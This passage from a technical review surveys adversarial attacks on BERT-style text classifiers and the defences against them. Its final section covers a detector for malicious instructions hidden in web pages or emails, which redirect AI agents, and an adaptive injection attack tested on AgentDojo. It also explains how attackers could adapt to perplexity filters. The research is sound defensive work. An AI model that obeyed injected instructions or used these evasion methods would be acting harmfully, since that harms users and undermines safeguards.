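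A stricter similarity threshold would not reliably remove the mislabelled examples. Xu and Veeramachaneni found that rewrites with higher similarity scores were more likely to keep their label on SNLI, but on MR the Universal Sentence Encoder's score made little difference, and on AG News higher scores went with slightly lower agreement. A version of the sampler guided by that encoder got only 57.5% agreement on MR. By the same calculation, training on its output would have given the classifier the wrong label about two times in five.

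Morris and colleagues compared training on loosely and strictly constrained adversarial examples. From the 9,595 training reviews in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and a stricter version they had adjusted to human judgement produced 825. They added each set to a separate copy of the training data and trained BERT on each copy from five random starting points. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the stricter version's slightly raised it. Neither set significantly changed robustness when the researchers attacked the new classifiers on 1,000 test reviews.

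The strict examples made up only 8% of the enlarged training set, so this isn't a fair test of the effect of many good examples. The results also varied widely between starting points. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues, who had reported a benefit from adversarial training, may have trained one model per dataset and been lucky. Xu and Veeramachaneni don't report the spread between runs either, so the small differences in their table are weak evidence, though luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 40 points.

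### Attacking the old classifier or the new one

Some of the disagreement over adversarial training comes from how researchers test it. Xu, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2022), in *In Situ Augmentation for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, distinguish two procedures. A researcher can generate examples against the original classifier and show them to the defended one, or attack the defended classifier directly. They measured the average percentage-point gain in after-attack accuracy over five datasets and five word-level attacks. LMAg is their own defence.

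| Defence | Examples made against the old classifier | Attacks on the defended classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on TextFooler | +53.7 | +6.6 |
| LMAg | +51.5 | +17.3 |

Testing a defended classifier on rewrites that fooled the original one makes the defence look more effective than it is, because most attacks stop as soon as they succeed. A rewrite that only just fooled the original classifier may fail against any new one, even though a few more steps would have found one that worked. Running the attack again on the defended classifier avoids this problem and is also more realistic, since an attacker normally deals with whatever classifier is in service.

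LMAg leaves the classifier alone and rewrites the incoming text:

1. For each word, calculate how strongly the classifier's top score responds to a small change in the word's vector.
2. Pick a fifth of the positions at random, favouring the words with the strongest response, and mask them.
3. Let BERT fill the gaps.
4. Do this ten times and take the majority label of the ten versions.

The random choice in step 2 is meant to preserve the label. If LMAg masked every opinion word in a review, BERT might write a review with the opposite opinion. Like the attack, the defence therefore relies on rewriting that preserves the label. It also slightly lowers accuracy on unaltered texts.

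Xu and colleagues designed LMAg to undo a few influential word substitutions, but a restructured sentence may not contain any. In the eight-word headline "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", LMAg would mask one word per version, which could remove "full" but couldn't restore the passive voice.

Rusert and Srinivasan, in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, base their defence explicitly on the observation that leading attacks make minimal changes, an assumption that a whole-sentence rewrite violates. Gupta, Blum and colleagues, in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, train a model to turn adversarial inputs into harmless ones, and report better protection than earlier defences across four datasets and five attacks. Such a model is freer to undo structural changes, provided its training includes some. Hauser and colleagues combined extra training data with a later check on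 the input and eliminated a large portion of successful synonym attacks, which they take as further evidence that BERT is more robust than its critics claim.

### Perplexity filters and SHIELD

The R&R paper tests two defences against its own attack. The first uses perplexity to filter out improbable text. The second, SHIELD, replaces a classifier's last layer with several prediction heads and randomly varies their weights, so that an attacker gets inconsistent feedback.

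| Dataset | No defence | Perplexity filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 54.1% | 22.3% | – |
| Fake news | 57.0% | 23.1% | 59.4% |

Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences fail against R&R is too strong. SHIELD did fail on the fake-news dataset, where the attack succeeded about as often as before. But the filter was a partial defence on both datasets, stopping nearly six in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although more than a fifth of attacks still worked.

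These success rates don't show how many genuine texts such a filter would reject. A deployed filter never sees the original text, so it can't use a perplexity ratio. It has to judge each incoming text on its own and may reject genuine film reviews.

An attacker who knew about the filter could also adapt. R&R's score already penalises any rise in perplexity, so the attacker would only need to increase that penalty or reject sentences above the filter's limit. If the filter was tested only on finished examples, its results have the same weakness as tests that use examples made against the old classifier.

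### Why proofs of robustness stop at word swaps

A certificate of robustness is a proof that a classifier gives the correct label to every permitted version of a text. Jia and colleagues could certify classifiers against word substitution in 2019 because their threat model gives each position its own fixed list of allowed words.

A simple classifier might give each word a score, add the scores, and call a review positive if the total is above zero. A 20-word review with eight possible substitutes for each word has 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹, counting the original. To check whether the classifier calls them all positive, one can add up the lowest score available at each position, which requires only 180 word scores. If that total is above zero, so is the total for every other version.

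Jia and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks with interval bound propagation. The method draws a box around the vectors of the permitted words at each position and calculates how much any choice of vectors within the boxes could change each layer's output. The bounds get looser with each layer, and Xu and colleagues say that the method can't handle transformers such as BERT.

Newer certificates still depend on word lists. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both certify the set

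S(x) = { w′₁ … w′ₙ : each w′ᵢ is either wᵢ or one of its listed synonyms }

where a word's synonyms are its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance.

*CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models by randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common label. In a simple version, each copy of a 20-word review shows only two of its words, so changing one word affects a tenth of the copies. If 90% of the copies had the correct label before the change, at least 80% still do, and the most common label stays the same. But rewriting the whole review affects every copy, so the guarantee no longer holds.

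The set of rewrites that Xu and colleagues defined in 2020 by perplexity and cosine similarity is much harder to certify. It has no separate list of allowed words for each position, because whether one swap is allowed depends on the others. A proof could use lists long enough to cover every case, but replacing one word in a long text barely changes its similarity to the original, so each list would have to contain almost the entire vocabulary. The perplexity condition would shrink the set, but using it in a proof requires bounds for GPT-2 as well as for the classifier.

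The set doesn't limit length. Repeating a text leaves the direction of its summed word vectors unchanged, so its cosine similarity to the original stays at 1, and GPT-2 predicts repeated text well.

The certificate would be undesirable even if someone overcame these problems. Even the strict limits can allow "bad" to replace "good" in a short review, and a certified classifier would have to keep labelling that review positive, so a classifier that agreed with human readers on every text could not be certified. Synonym lists can cause the same problem when they contain bad synonyms, but people can inspect and correct a list.

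### When one word is enough

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025), in *Single Word Change Is All You Need*, moved away from whole-sentence rewriting. They noticed that attacks that can change many words often succeed by changing just one. The table gives the share of successful examples that changed only one word.

| Attack | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.0% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 35.8% | 66.6% |
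| CLARE | 38.6% | 66.2% |

In Chandler's (2025) MIT News article, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Veeramachaneni says that adversarial examples changed only one word "most of the time". That is true of BAE and CLARE on MR, but not of any of the three attacks on AG News.

To measure the weakness, Xu and colleagues define κ(w) for each word w in the vocabulary V. It is the share of correctly classified sentences whose prediction changes when w replaces a word at some position. Robustness to single-word changes, ρ, is one minus the average κ:

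ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) · Σ κ(w)

With a vocabulary of three words whose κ values were 50%, 10% and 0%, ρ would be 80%.

Trying every word in every position took 197 hours on a graphics card for AG News and 115 hours for MR. The resulting ρ was 90.9% for AG News and 83.8% for MR. On MR, 95% of all words could each change the prediction for at least 12.4% of reviews. For routine use, a faster method uses gradients to try the most promising substitutions first. It slightly overestimates ρ because it misses some substitutions that would change the prediction.

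The definition of ρ does not require rewrites to preserve meaning or fluency. If replacing "superb" with "awful" changes the classifier's answer from positive to negative, ρ falls even though the new answer is correct. A perfect sentiment classifier would therefore score below 100%, and pushing ρ towards 100% eventually makes a classifier worse.

SP-Attack, the attack in the 2024 preprint, checks meaning by counting a rewrite as successful only if its Universal Sentence Encoder cosine similarity to the original is above 0.8. It tries only the 50 words with the highest κ. Against BERT, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG News stories and 93.5% of MR reviews. Human annotators judged that 93% of its MR examples kept their label, compared with 69% of TextFooler's. Chandler describes a different check, in which a large language model decides whether two sentences mean the same. The preprint reports only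 the encoder and human checks, so its results aren't evidence of how well a language model judges meaning.

The matching defence, SP-Defense, adds texts with one substituted word to the training data. These are its average effects over four datasets, in percentage points:

| Measure | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| ρ on training texts | +14.6 | +13.9 |
| ρ on test texts | +8.7 | +8.4 |
| Success rate of SP-Attack | −30.4 | −21.2 |

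The paper's main gains in ρ were measured on texts the classifier had trained on, and the gains on new texts were smaller. On MR, BERT's ρ reached 99.8% on training texts but 83.1% on test texts. The drop in attack success also varied, from 49 points for BERT on AG News to zero for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on MR.

SP-Defense doesn't check whether its training substitutions keep the label. For some, it chooses the word predicted to hurt the classifier most, which in a film review may well reverse the opinion. For others, it inserts words that are much more common in other classes, so a positive review might gain the word "dull" and still be labelled positive. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most slightly more than a point, but any harm would show up on pairs of reviews in which one word reverses the verdict, and few ordinary test sets contain such pairs.

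Changing one word is often enough to fool a classifier, and one-word changes take less computation to find and are easier for people to check than whole-sentence rewrites. This makes them the better way to show that a classifier is weak. They are a poor test of robustness, though, because a classifier that resists them may still fail on whole-sentence rewrites. SP-Defense reduced the success of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE in 20 of 24 comparisons, but none of those attacks restructures a sentence. In the 2021 experiments, classifiers trained on TextFooler's word swaps remained almost as vulnerable to the sampler as before.

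*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports that paraphrasing sentences with a small language model lowered accuracy in detecting AI-generated text more sharply than replacing words with WordNet synonyms. The scales for the two attacks aren't equivalent, though, since one counts rewritten sentences and the other counts replaced words.

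### Training detectors on paraphrases

Language models now make it easy to train classifiers on paraphrases of whole sentences. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) trains a detector of AI-generated text this way. It keeps only paraphrases with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the original, because lower thresholds let in paraphrases that changed the meaning and higher ones removed useful variety. The detector's training can also include a loss term that pulls the vectors of a text and its paraphrase together and pushes those of human-written and AI-generated text apart.

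A model's paraphrase of an AI-written text is still AI-written even if the meaning changes, so similarity of meaning shouldn't decide its label. The same was true of computer-generated product reviews. The similarity threshold may still keep the training texts realistic.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides the best evidence that training on paraphrases can work. Its detector protects AI agents from instructions, such as an order to send money, that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. It judges each sentence by its own vector and by how much removing the sentence changes the vector of the user's request and the document together.

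They compared two kinds of adversarial training. One uses a language model's paraphrases of the malicious instructions, which are not designed to fool the detector. The other shifts the sentence's vector in the direction that most increases the detector's error, much like the panda attack, whether or not any real sentence has the resulting vector.

The researchers then tested the detectors against an attack that kept rewriting its instructions in response to the defended agent. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this attack succeeded 52.5% of the time on the benchmark AgentDojo with no defence, and 8.0% with the detector before adversarial training. Either kind of training could lower the rate further, even to zero, though the agent then completed modestly fewer tasks. Training on paraphrases usually preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness. The extra security had almost no effect on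 usefulness in banking tasks, but in tasks on the code-hosting site GitHub the agent lost a lot of usefulness for little gain in security.

This test avoids a problem with most attacks on sentiment classifiers, where a rewrite can count as a success even if it has changed the meaning of the text. Here an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so a rewrite that loses its malicious meaning fails, and no similarity threshold is necessary.

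Since shifting vectors worked nearly as well as paraphrasing, Liu and colleagues suggest that certified defences designed for continuous inputs might also apply here. Such a defence would prove that the detector flags every sentence whose vector lies close enough to that of a malicious original, including restructured ones. The detector would therefore also flag any harmless sentence that the encoder places too close to a malicious one, such as "do not send the money" beside "send the money".
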